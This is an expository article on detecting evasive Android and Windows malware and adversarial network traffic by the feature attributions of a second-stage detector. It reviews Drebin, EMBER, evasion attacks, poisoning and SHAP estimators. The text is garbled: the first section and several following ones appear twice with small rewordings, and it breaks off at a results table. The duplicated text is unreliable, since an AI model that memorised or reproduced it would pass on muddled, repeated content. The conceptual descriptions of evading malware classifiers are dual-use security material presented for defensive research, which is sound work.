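# Detecting adversarial malware and network traffic by their feature attributions

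## What evasive samples are and what the detectors look at

Machine-learning malware detectors learn from large collections of software that people have labelled malicious or legitimate. For a new file, the detector extracts measurable properties, called features, and uses them to compute a score. If the score is above a threshold, the detector classifies the file as malware. Intrusion detectors do the same with network traffic. To avoid detection, malware writers can change a file until its score drops below the threshold, and a few small changes are often enough. One proposed defence computes how much each feature contributed to the score, then uses a second model to check whether the pattern of contributions is unusual. The original detector is called the base classifier, and the second model is called the second-stage detector.

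*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a detector that adds up one learned weight for every feature an Android app contains, and illustrates it with an app that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permission to send texts has a weight of 1.2, a request for the phone hardware 0.3, and the address of a dubious server 0.6. The total of 2.1 is above the threshold of 1.0, so the base classifier catches the app. The app's author then adds four components of a kind common in legitimate apps, whose weights sum to −1.4. The score falls to 0.7 and the app passes as benign, although it still contains all the harmful code and still sends the messages.

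The altered app is called an evasive sample or, more generally, an adversarial example. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, define evasion as manipulation at test time, where the attacker changes the malicious input but has no influence over the classifier's training data. Poisoning is an attack on the training data itself. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, added altered malware with false "benign" labels to a training set. These samples made up only 0.5% of the data, but the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Defences based on feature contributions are designed to counter evasion. They assume the base classifier is sound, and contributions computed from a poisoned model would reflect whatever it had learned from the poisoned data.

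Evasion can also take only a few changes. Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew all the weights of a Drebin-style classifier. Changing two features per app reduced the share of malware the classifier detected to 60%. For a variant that capped every weight, so that no single feature had much influence, detection fell to 60% only after fifteen features per app were changed.

### Three kinds of input

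Most research on this defence uses one of three input representations, and they differ enough that a result for one may not hold for another.

Drebin's features are yes/no facts about an Android app, which the system reads from the app's files without running it. Four sets come from the manifest, the file that lists the hardware an app needs, the permissions it requests, its named components, and the system events it responds to. Another four come from the code: calls to restricted functions, permissions the code actually uses, calls that Arp and colleagues considered suspicious, and network addresses. Every distinct string in these sets becomes one position in a vector, with a 1 if the app contains it and a 0 otherwise. Arp and colleagues had roughly 545,000 positions, and any one app has a 1 in only a tiny fraction of them, so the vector is sparse.

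The length of a "Drebin" vector varies a lot between papers because the features depend on which apps the researchers collected. Demontis and colleagues extracted more than a million features and kept the 10,000 that best separated malware from benign apps, with no significant loss of accuracy. The usual base classifier is a linear support vector machine, which learns one weight per feature to separate the two classes by the widest possible margin. In the original evaluation, it caught 94% of malware and falsely flagged 1% of benign apps.

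*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) does a similar job for Windows executables, but with numbers. It turns each file, whatever its size, into a vector of 2,351 values. One group of 256 values is a histogram of how often each possible byte occurs. Another 256 record how often byte values occur at different levels of local entropy, a measure of how random a stretch of the file looks (compressed or encrypted content scores high). The rest cover general file properties, header fields, sections, printable strings, and the functions the program imports from Windows libraries or exports to other programs. Later versions of the format have 2,381 and 2,568 values, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025).

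Imports take up 1,280 of the original 2,351 positions. There are too many function names to give each its own position, so a hash function assigns every name to one of a fixed number of bins, and unrelated names can share a bin. A large contribution from such a bin therefore can't be traced to one function the way a Drebin contribution can. The standard base classifier here is an ensemble of decision trees from the LightGBM library, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

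Network datasets such as CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IoT2023 describe traffic by summary statistics. A flow is one exchange between two machines, and its statistics include its duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, the gaps between packets, and counts of protocol flags. The vectors are short, with around 80 values in CIC-IDS2017 and fewer than 50 in CIC-IoT2023. No single base classifier is standard. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reviews 61 papers, which include attacks on support vector machines, random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and several types of neural network.

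### Editing a vector and editing a program

On paper, evasion is a small optimisation problem. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, write it for Drebin features as

minimise *f*(*x*′) subject to ‖*x* − *x*′‖₁ ≤ *ε*, with *x*′ ≥ *x* and every entry of *x*′ equal to 0 or 1.

Here *x* is the original malicious vector, *x*′ is the altered one and *f* is the base classifier's score. Since entries can only be 0 or 1, the first constraint limits the number of changed features to *ε*. The second allows only changes from 0 to 1, so the attacker can add to the app but not remove anything from it.

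That restriction exists because an extra permission doesn't affect an app's existing functions, whereas malware that loses a permission it needs stops working. Removing features from the code is possible in principle, but Demontis and colleagues point out that hiding one call can introduce others that look just as suspicious, and that a careless deletion can make Android shut the app down. Additions have limits too. Many of the easy ones are code that never runs, and Melis and colleagues note that a feature extractor could discard such code, which would force the attacker to edit the working parts of the program.

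Windows features leave an attacker less freedom. Adding content to a file changes its size, byte histogram and entropy readings together. The histogram records proportions, so increasing one byte value's share reduces the shares of the others. If an attacker changes one of the 2,351 feature values and leaves the rest alone, usually no real file could have the resulting set of values.

Flow statistics are even more constrained. Average packet size is total bytes divided by number of packets, so changing one of the three means changing at least one of the others. Alatwi and Morisset criticize attacks borrowed from image recognition for ignoring such constraints. These attacks add 0.1 to a feature that can only be 0 or 1, or mark a flow as belonging to two categories at once. Alatwi and Morisset also describe an experiment in which standard image attacks fooled a traffic classifier 99.84% of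 the time, although the experimenters considered those methods unsuited to producing flows that real packets could generate.

A feature-space attack edits only the feature vector. A realisable attack produces a program that still runs and does its damage, or traffic that could cross a network. The difference matters when judging a second-stage detector, because if the evasive samples in a test contain impossible values, the detector may be detecting those values, which a few lines of validity checking would do as well.

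Košťál and Jureček altered real Windows malware files with automatic tools designed to preserve their function. This produced 44,347 altered files, sorted by malware family, and 98.35% of them got past a classifier trained on EMBER data. I would not take that figure as the effect of the alterations, because the same classifier had caught only 42.1% of the source files before they were altered.

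## What evasive samples are and what the detectors look at

Machine-learning malware detectors learn from large collections of software that people have labelled malicious or legitimate. For a new file, the detector extracts measurable properties, called features, and computes a score from them. If the score is above a threshold, the detector classifies the file as malware. Intrusion detectors do the same with network traffic. Malware writers have an incentive to change their files until the score drops, and a few small changes can be enough. One proposed defence computes how much each feature contributed to the score of the original detector, called the base classifier. A second model, called the second-stage detector, then checks whether that pattern of contributions is unusual.

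*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) uses an Android app that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers to illustrate a detector that adds up one learned weight for each feature an app contains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permission to send texts has a weight of 1.2, a request for the phone hardware 0.3, and the address of a dubious server 0.6. The total of 2.1 exceeds the threshold of 1.0, so the base classifier flags the app as malware. The app's author then adds four components of a kind common in legitimate apps, whose weights sum to −1.4. The score falls to 0.7 and the app passes as benign, although it still contains all the harmful code and still sends the messages.

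The altered app is an evasive sample, or more generally an adversarial example. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) define evasion as manipulation at test time, in which the attacker changes the malicious input but has no influence over the classifier's training data. Poisoning is an attack on the training data itself. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) added altered malware with false "benign" labels to a training set, amounting to just 0.5% of the data, and the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A defence that uses feature contributions addresses only evasion. It assumes the base classifier is sound, and contributions computed from a poisoned model would reflect any errors the model learned from the poisoned data.

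Evasion can also take few changes. Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew all the weights in a Drebin classifier, and the classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after two features per app were changed. In a variant that capped every weight to limit the influence of any single feature, detection fell to 60% only after fifteen features per app were changed.

### Three kinds of input

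Studies of this defence repeatedly use three ways of describing an input, which differ enough that a result for one may not hold for another.

Drebin extracts yes/no features from an Android app's files without running the app. Four sets of features come from the manifest, a file in which the app declares the hardware and permissions it needs, its named components, and the system events that should trigger it. The other four come from the code and cover calls to restricted functions, permissions the code actually uses, calls that Arp and colleagues considered suspicious, and network addresses. Each distinct string in these sets has its own position in a vector, set to 1 if the app contains the string and 0 otherwise. Arp and colleagues had roughly 545,000 positions, and any one app has 1s in only a tiny fraction of them, so the vector is sparse.

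The length of a Drebin vector varies a lot between papers because the features depend on which apps the researchers collected. Demontis and colleagues extracted more than a million features and kept the 10,000 that best separated malware from benign apps, with no significant loss of accuracy. The usual base classifier is a linear support vector machine, which learns one weight per feature to separate the two classes by the widest possible margin. In the original evaluation, it detected 94% of malware and raised a false alarm on 1% of benign apps.

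*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) represents Windows executables in a similar way, but with numbers instead of yes/no facts. It turns each file, whatever its size, into a vector of 2,351 values. Of these, 256 are a histogram of how often each possible byte occurs. Another 256 record how byte values occur together with local entropy, a measure of how random a stretch of the file looks (compressed or encrypted content scores high). The rest cover general file properties, header fields, sections, printable strings, and the functions the program imports from Windows libraries or exports to other programs. Later versions have 2,381 and 2,568 values, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025).

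Imports take up 1,280 of the original 2,351 positions. There are too many function names to give each its own position, so a hash function assigns every name to one of a fixed number of bins, and unrelated names can land in the same bin. Unlike in Drebin, then, a large contribution from a bin doesn't identify a single function. The standard base classifier here is an ensemble of decision trees from the LightGBM library, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

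Network datasets such as CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IoT2023 describe traffic by summary statistics. For a flow (one exchange between two machines), these include its duration, the number of packets and bytes, the gaps between packets, and counts of protocol flags. The vectors are short, with around 80 values in CIC-IDS2017 and fewer than 50 in CIC-IoT2023. Researchers have no standard base classifier. In *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a review of 61 papers, Alatwi and Morisset (2021) found attacks on support vector machines, random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and several types of neural network.

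### Editing a vector and editing a program

On paper, evasion is a small optimisation problem. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, set it up for Drebin features in a form that amounts to

minimise *f*(*x*′) subject to ‖*x* − *x*′‖₁ ≤ *ε*, with *x*′ ≥ *x* and every entry of *x*′ equal to 0 or 1.

Here *x* is the original malicious vector, *x*′ is the altered one and *f* is the base classifier's score. Since entries can only be 0 or 1, the first constraint limits the number of changed features to *ε*. The second allows only changes from 0 to 1, so the attacker can add features to the app but not remove them.

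That restriction exists because adding a permission doesn't affect an app's existing functions, whereas malware that loses a permission it needs stops working. Removing features from the code is possible in principle, but Demontis and colleagues point out that hiding one call can introduce other suspicious ones, and that a careless deletion can make Android shut down the app. Additions are also limited, because many of the easy ones are code that never runs. Melis and colleagues note that a defender could discard features from such code, which would force the attacker to edit the working parts of the program.

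Windows features leave an attacker less freedom. Adding content to a file changes its size, byte histogram and entropy values together. The histogram is a set of proportions, so a larger share for one byte value means smaller shares for others. If an attacker changes one histogram entry and leaves the rest of the feature vector alone, no real file can match the result.

Flow statistics constrain one another in the same way. Average packet size is total bytes divided by number of packets, so nobody can change one of the three alone. Alatwi and Morisset object that attacks borrowed from image recognition ignore such constraints. These attacks may add 0.1 to a feature that can only be 0 or 1, or mark a flow as belonging to two categories at once. Their review also describes an experiment in which standard image attacks fooled a traffic classifier 99.84% of the time, although the experimenters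 judged those attacks unsuitable for producing realistic flows.

A feature-space attack edits only the feature vector. A realisable attack produces a program that still runs and does its damage, or traffic that could cross a network. The distinction matters for judging a second-stage detector because, if the evasive samples in a test contain impossible values, the detector may be detecting those values, which a few lines of validity checking would catch just as well.

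Four general-purpose algorithms turn up repeatedly in this research:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every feature by the same small amount, in one step, in the direction that maximises a straight-line estimate of the classifier's error.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) minimises the malicious score (or maximises the error) over many smaller steps, and after each one pulls the input back inside the permitted limits.
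- DeepFool minimises the size of the change that carries an input across the classifier's decision boundary.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty that lasts until the classifier gives the wrong answer.

All four need gradients, which can be computed for neural networks and linear models but not for decision trees. An attacker facing a tree-based classifier such as LightGBM has to query it repeatedly, or craft the change against a substitute model and hope that it also fools the original.

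Košťál and Jureček avoided the feature-space problem by working with real files. They altered Windows malware with automatic tools that aim to preserve its function, producing 44,347 files with family labels. Of these, 98.35% evaded a classifier trained on EMBER data, but that figure overstates the effect of the alterations because the same classifier detected only 42.1% of the source files before they were altered. The collection therefore mixes evasive samples with malware that the classifier would have missed anyway.

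### The defence in four steps

1. The base classifier computes a score *f*(*x*) for the input and gives its verdict.
2. An attribution method computes the attribution vector, which has one number per feature, stating how much that feature moved the score for this particular input.
3. A summary step reduces the vector to an attribution profile, such as how evenly the contributions spread, which features rank highest, or how the positive and negative contributions balance. A detector can also take the vector whole.
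4. The second-stage detector, which may be a trained model or a plain threshold, decides whether somebody altered the input to evade the base classifier.

For a linear model, the second step takes very little computation because the contribution of each feature present is its weight. The doctored text-message app has three positive contributions that sum to 2.1 and four negative ones that sum to −1.4, which gives a total of 0.7. The defence assumes that ordinary benign apps seldom reach 0.7 through a similar mix of positive and negative contributions. Other models need more complex formulas to calculate the contributions.

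Earlier work used the first three steps for other purposes. Arp and colleagues showed users the highest-weighted features of a detected app to explain the detection. Melis and colleagues computed attributions for each app and summarised how evenly they were spread, to compare the robustness of whole classifiers. The fourth step uses the same quantities to decide whether a single input is adversarial.

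Steps two and three collect no new information about the file. With the base classifier and the attribution method fixed, the feature vector determines the attribution vector, so two inputs with identical features get identical attributions. Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers who imitated benign apps, and after many changes the malware's feature vectors became very similar to benign ones. They concluded that no learning technique could then separate the two with satisfying accuracy, and blamed the choice of features. A second-stage detector that uses the same features has the same limit. Attributions might still make a difference between feature vectors easier to find when one exists.

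The second-stage detector matters most for inputs that the base classifier has labeled benign, because a file labeled malicious has already raised an alarm. The inputs labeled benign are a mix of legitimate software, unaltered malware that the base classifier missed, and successful evasions. Separating evasive samples from malware that the base classifier already catches is an easier and less useful test of the detector.

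### Measuring a second-stage detector

The detection rate is the share of evasive samples that the second-stage detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags, where a clean sample is any input that nobody altered to fool the base classifier. Papers also use these terms for the base classifier, where they mean the shares of malware and of benign software that it flags. Drebin's 94% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate therefore doesn't measure how well evasive samples are detected.

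Both rates depend on the threshold. Anderson and Roth report that the original EMBER classifier catches 98.2% of malware with false alarms on under 1% of benign files, and about 93% with false alarms on under 0.1%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. For a second-stage detector, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen evasive sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

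A high AUC can still hide a poor detector. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first, and tested their EMBER2024 classifier on these together with the benign part of their test set. The AUC was 0.954. On a different curve, which tracks what fraction of the alarms are correct, the area was only 0.572, because benign files vastly outnumbered the malicious ones. (Joyce and colleagues call these files evasive. In the sense used here most of them may be clean, since nobody is known to have altered them against this classifier.)

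Some papers use "clean" and "benign" interchangeably, but unaltered malware is clean and malicious. Suppose a clean test set is half legitimate software and half ordinary malware, and a second-stage detector flags 5% of it, which is reported as a 5% false positive rate. The flagged files could all be malware, in which case the detector has flagged no legitimate programs, or they could all be legitimate, in which case it has flagged one legitimate program in ten.

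## How an attribution is computed for each sample

An attribution method measures how much a feature contributed to a score by comparing the base classifier's score for the input with the score it would give if that feature were absent. Most classifiers can't process a vector with a missing value, so the method substitutes the feature's value from a reference input, called the baseline. The obvious baseline for Drebin vectors is all zeros, which represents an app with no features, but EMBER and flow vectors have no equally obvious choice. In the formulas below, *f* is the base classifier's score, *x* the input, *b* the baseline, *M* the number of features and *φᵢ* the attribution of feature *i*.

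### Four formulas

Leave-one-out sets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the score drops:

*φᵢ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *xᵢ* replaced by *bᵢ*).

Leave-one-out attribution evaluates the classifier once on the intact input and once more for each feature. It treats the classifier as a black box, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used it in *ML-LOO* to detect altered images, replacing each pixel with a reference value such as 0. A feature already at its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, so it needs no evaluation. With a baseline of zeros, an app with 50 of Drebin's 545,000 features takes 51 evaluations rather than 545,001.

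Gradient times input estimates the same drop from the slope of the score at *x*:

*φᵢ* = *xᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*.

A single backward pass through a neural network gives all the slopes at once, so this method needs the least computation of the four. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of how it can fail, in which the score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero even though it accounts for the entire score. Decision trees are a worse case, because their score changes only in jumps and the slope is zero everywhere else.

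Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

*φᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient calls, regardless of the number of features. Because the path crosses the region where the score was still rising, features can receive credit even if the score is flat near the sample. The attributions also satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). Leave-one-out and gradient times input don't guarantee this.

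Completeness gives the attributions a definite scale, but with a fixed baseline their sum is just the score minus a constant. Anything a second-stage detector learns beyond the score must therefore come from how that total is distributed among the features.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when feature *i* has its turn. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by the set *S* of features that come before *i* gives

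*φᵢ* = Σ over *S* of [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *v*(*S*) is the score with only the features in *S* at their actual values. Shapley values satisfy completeness and need no gradients. The obstacle is the number of subsets, 2 to the power *M*. For the original EMBER format, that number has 708 digits.

All four formulas reduce to weight times value for a linear classifier with a baseline of zeros, so they give the same attributions for the original Drebin classifier. The choice of formula matters when the effect of one feature depends on another.

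### Two redundant features

For example, a detector could score an app with *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₁ is permission to send texts and *x*₂ is a call to the function that sends them. The score is 1 if the app has at least one of these features and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1), an app with both features, and the baseline is (0, 0), an app with neither.

- Leave-one-out: removing *x*₁ leaves *f*(0, 1) = 1, so the drop is 1 − 1 = 0. The same holds for *x*₂, and the vector is (0, 0).
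- Gradient times input: the slope for *x*₁ is 1 − *x*₂, which is 0 at (1, 1). By symmetry the vector is again (0, 0).
- Integrated gradients: at the point (*α*, *α*) on the path both slopes are 1 − *α*, and the integral of 1 − *α* from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The vector is (1/2, 1/2).
- Shapley values: whichever feature comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so the vector is (1/2, 1/2).

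Two redundant malicious features can therefore get zero attribution from one method and nonzero attribution from another. A second-stage detector that uses leave-one-out would receive zeros for the two features that fully explain the verdict. If the app had only the permission, all four methods would return (1, 0).

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree either. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of *f* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3), again with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is smaller all along the path, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other somewhat subjective. Theorems show that each method is the only one with certain desirable properties, but only within a class of methods chosen beforehand. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*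 (2026) makes this point about integrated gradients, for which each such theorem fixes the class and the path in advance.

### SHAP estimators and what they cost

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of practical approximations to Shapley values. SHAP defines *v*(*S*) as the expected score when only the features in *S* are known. To estimate it, software usually fills in the other features from a background set (a sample of real inputs) rather than from a single baseline. The attributions then add up to the score for the input minus the average score over the background set, a property called local accuracy.

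KernelSHAP works on any classifier. It draws random subsets of features. For each subset, it keeps those features' values, fills in the rest from the background set and records the average score. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the score from which features were kept. The coefficients estimate the Shapley values only if the regression gives each subset of size *s* the weight (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)], where *M* is the number of features and C(*M*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. This weight is largest for very small and very large subsets.

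A regression with *M* unknown coefficients needs at least roughly *M* subsets, and each subset requires one evaluation per background row. With 100 background rows, one EMBER file needs about 235,000 evaluations. A Drebin vector needs a million when cut down to 10,000 features, and 54.5 million with all 545,000 positions. Solving the regression also takes time proportional to *M*³.

TreeSHAP is much faster but works only on trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how it goes through each tree once, tracking the share of all feature subsets that would reach each branch instead of trying each subset separately. The time is proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the maximum number of leaves and *D* the maximum depth, and doesn't depend on the number of features. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the brute-force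 calculation takes time proportional to *TLM*2ᴹ, where *M* is the number of features. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has a depth of 6, so *LD*² is 2,304. LightGBM often grows lopsided trees, which are deeper and take longer. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one factor of *D*, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that this faster version is numerically unstable.

Two variants of SHAP for trees are common. The path-dependent variant needs no background set. When a tree splits on an absent feature, this variant follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training samples went each way. The interventional variant fills in absent features from a background set and takes more computation as that set grows. The two variants can give different attribution vectors for the same file and model.

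DeepExplainer is the SHAP estimator for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that runs the network on the input and on a reference, and passes the difference in output backwards layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs to each neuron. DeepExplainer does this with each background row as the reference and averages the results. Its running time depends on the size of the background set and the network, and the number of features affects it only by changing the network's size. One drawback is that two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions because their internal structure differs, as Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated for DeepLIFT.

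| Method | Requires | Tree ensembles? | EMBER vector (2,351 values) | Drebin vector (545,000 positions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Scores only | Yes | 2,352 evaluations | Number of features present + 1, with a baseline of zeros |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | No | 1 gradient call | 1 gradient call |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | No | 20 to 300 gradient calls | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
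| Exact Shapley values | Scores only | In principle | 2²³⁵¹ evaluations | 2ᵏ for *k* features present, with a baseline of zeros |
| KernelSHAP, 100 background rows | Scores only | Yes, but slowly | At least about 235,000 evaluations | At least about 54.5 million evaluations |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | The trees themselves | Yes, and nothing else | One walk per tree | One walk per tree |
| DeepExplainer, 100 background rows | The network's layers | No | About 100 backward passes | About 100 backward passes |

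For the standard LightGBM classifier on EMBER features, TreeSHAP is the practical option, and leave-one-out is a slower alternative. To use integrated gradients, an operator would have to replace the classifier or compute attributions on a neural network that imitates it, and those attributions would describe the network rather than the original classifier.

### Settings that change the vector

The choice of baseline or background set probably affects the attributions most. For a linear classifier with weights *wᵢ*, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as *wᵢ* × (*xᵢ* − the background average of feature *i*), assuming independent features. The text-message app's request for the phone hardware had a weight of 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 with a baseline of zeros. If 80% of the background apps make the same request, it contributes 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06.

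When the baseline is the average of the background apps, features the app lacks can also get non-zero attributions. Suppose a common component of legitimate apps has a weight of −0.35, and 60% of the background apps contain it. An app without the component gets an attribution of −0.35 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.21 for it, whereas a baseline of zeros gives 0. An attribution vector with a few dozen non-zero entries can become one with many thousands, which changes any profile that depends on the spread of the attributions or the balance of their signs.

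Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024), a detector that uses integrated gradients, adopts the same rule. An EMBER vector of zeros may not satisfy it. No file has a byte histogram that sums to zero, so the classifier was never trained on such an input and could give it any score.

Another setting is the class whose score the method explains. Yang and colleagues explain whichever class the classifier predicted. A malware classifier has two classes whose probabilities sum to 1, so the attributions for "benign" are those for "malicious" with every sign reversed. When the predicted class changes, all the signs flip, even if the input has hardly changed. This doesn't affect Yang and colleagues' profile, which measures only spread, but a detector that uses signs could learn nothing beyond the base classifier's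 prediction. Always explaining the malicious class avoids this problem.

The score can be a probability or a logit, the unbounded number that the classifier converts into a probability. Near 0 or 1, the probability barely changes with the logit. Its slope with respect to the logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. If gradient times input gives the same vector for the logit at both points, the vector for the probability is about 250 times smaller at the second, with the same ranking of features. A detector that measures the spread of the probability's vector therefore partly measures the base classifier's confidence. Bhusal and colleagues also argue that converting logits to probabilities discards information that helps to detect adversarial inputs.

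### Malware features that depend on each other

The remaining setting is how SHAP fills in absent features, which matters most when features depend on each other, as EMBER features do. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) compares two methods. Interventional SHAP draws the absent features from other files regardless of the features it keeps, while conditional SHAP draws them only from files that match the input on the kept features.

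Interventional SHAP creates hybrids, such as the header of a small utility combined with the byte histogram of a compressed installer. Mohseni and colleagues prove that these hybrids don't follow the distribution of real files, because the kept and absent features come from separate files and are therefore independent, whereas in real files they are not. This proves only that the hybrids differ from real files as a population. They also make the stronger claim that no real executable would have such combinations of features, which is easy to confirm in some cases. For example, if half of a byte histogram comes from one file and half from another, the proportions will rarely add up to one. The base classifier learned nothing about such inputs, yet its scores for them determine the attributions.

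Conditional SHAP avoids the hybrids, but it divides credit among redundant features. Suppose *m* features all encode the same hidden property, so exactly that any one of them reveals the rest, and the classifier uses only one of them. The proof that each gets an equal share is short:

1. When no feature is known, the expected score is the average over all files, E[*f*].
2. As soon as any one of the *m* features is known, the others follow, and the expected score is *f*(*x*).
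3. Further features add no information, so the expected score stays at *f*(*x*).
4. In each order, therefore, the feature that comes first gets the whole difference *f*(*x*) − E[*f*], and the others get zero.
5. Each feature comes first in 1/*m* of the orders, so its Shapley value is (*f*(*x*) − E[*f*]) / *m*.

The feature that the classifier uses keeps only 1/*m* of its credit, and the rest goes to features that the classifier ignores.

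A feature the classifier ignores can receive an attribution even if it is only partly redundant with one the classifier uses. If the classifier uses only feature *B*, and feature *R* is correlated with *B*, Mohseni and colleagues show that *R* receives ½ × (E[*f* | *R* = *r*] − E[*f*]). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score is 0.3 and that files with this value of *R* average 0.7. Then *R* gets 0.2, although changing *R* would never change a verdict. In a second collection, files with the same value of *R* might average only 0.1, perhaps because legitimate installers are more common there. If the overall average is still 0.3, *R* gets −0.1, so the sign flips even though the classifier and the file are the same. Interventional SHAP gives *R* zero in both collections, because swapping its value never changes the score.

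These three results concern exact conditional SHAP, which none of the estimators above computes. KernelSHAP and DeepExplainer normally treat features as independent, so they estimate interventional SHAP. Path-dependent TreeSHAP approximates conditional SHAP but gives zero attribution to a feature that no tree splits on.

Mohseni and colleagues tested LightGBM and XGBoost, another library for tree ensembles, on EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, a third collection of Windows files. All the classifiers were accurate. LightGBM and XGBoost both had an AUC of 0.990 on EMBER-2018 and 0.996 on BODMAS. On EMBER-2024, LightGBM had an AUC of 0.964 and XGBoost had 0.953.

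On EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, they measured the average correlation between groups of features. The byte histogram, strings and byte-entropy groups formed a cluster in both datasets, more strongly in BODMAS, and correlated more weakly with the section and header groups. On EMBER-2024, they measured synergy, the information two groups give about the verdict together beyond what each gives alone. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among data directories, headers, digital signatures and imports. They conclude that redundancy dominates the two older datasets and synergy the newer one, but the contrast may partly reflect the change of measure. Synergy also doesn't prove that features are dependent, because two independent coin flips can jointly determine an outcome that neither predicts alone.

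Mohseni and colleagues tested redundancy only on EMBER-2018, by pairing 20 features with exact copies. With LightGBM, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, and the copies received 2.262. This is a loss of 49.5% for the originals, compared with the 50% that the formula predicts for *m* = 2. As the number of copies increased from 0 to 100, the loss settled between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%. With XGBoost, the loss was much less regular, with a mean of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80% of their attribution, and others briefly gained. Predictive accuracy didn't change.

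The formula's proof assumes a fixed classifier that ignores the copies. But TreeSHAP gives credit to a copy only if some tree splits on it, so the trees in the experiment must have been fitted with the copies present. Mohseni and colleagues explain the plateau and the erratic XGBoost results by how each library chooses splits among identical columns. The experiment is good evidence that credit moves when someone refits a model with redundant features, but it doesn't directly test conditional SHAP on a fixed model.

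The paper is about explanations for human analysts and doesn't test a second-stage detector, so its relevance to one is an inference. An analyst needs attributions that describe what the file does, but a second-stage detector needs only a pattern that differs between clean and evasive samples. Misleading attributions can work as well as accurate ones if they mislead in the same way every time. Once an operator has fixed the base classifier, the background set and the estimator's settings, the estimator divides credit among redundant features by the same rule for every file. Attributions become unstable when someone updates one of these parts. Retraining the base classifier could move credit between near-duplicate columns, as happened in the XGBoost test, and the second-stage detector would then be applying its old threshold to a new kind of vector. Refreshing the background set could have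 the same effect.

### Attributions on network traffic

Two evaluations of attribution quality on intrusion data found different methods to be best. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) used alerts that the rule-based system Suricata raised at Tallinn University of Technology over 60 days in 2022. They trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, and it misclassified 15 of 4,000 test alerts. On 2,000 of these test alerts, they compared SHAP (the DeepExplainer version), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores on random variations of the input.

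| Measure | DeepLIFT | SHAP | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.756 | 0.396 | 0.176 | 0.421 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.0008 | 0.0245 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Overlap with analysts' features (higher is better) | 0.675 | 0.474 | 0.341 | 0.525 |

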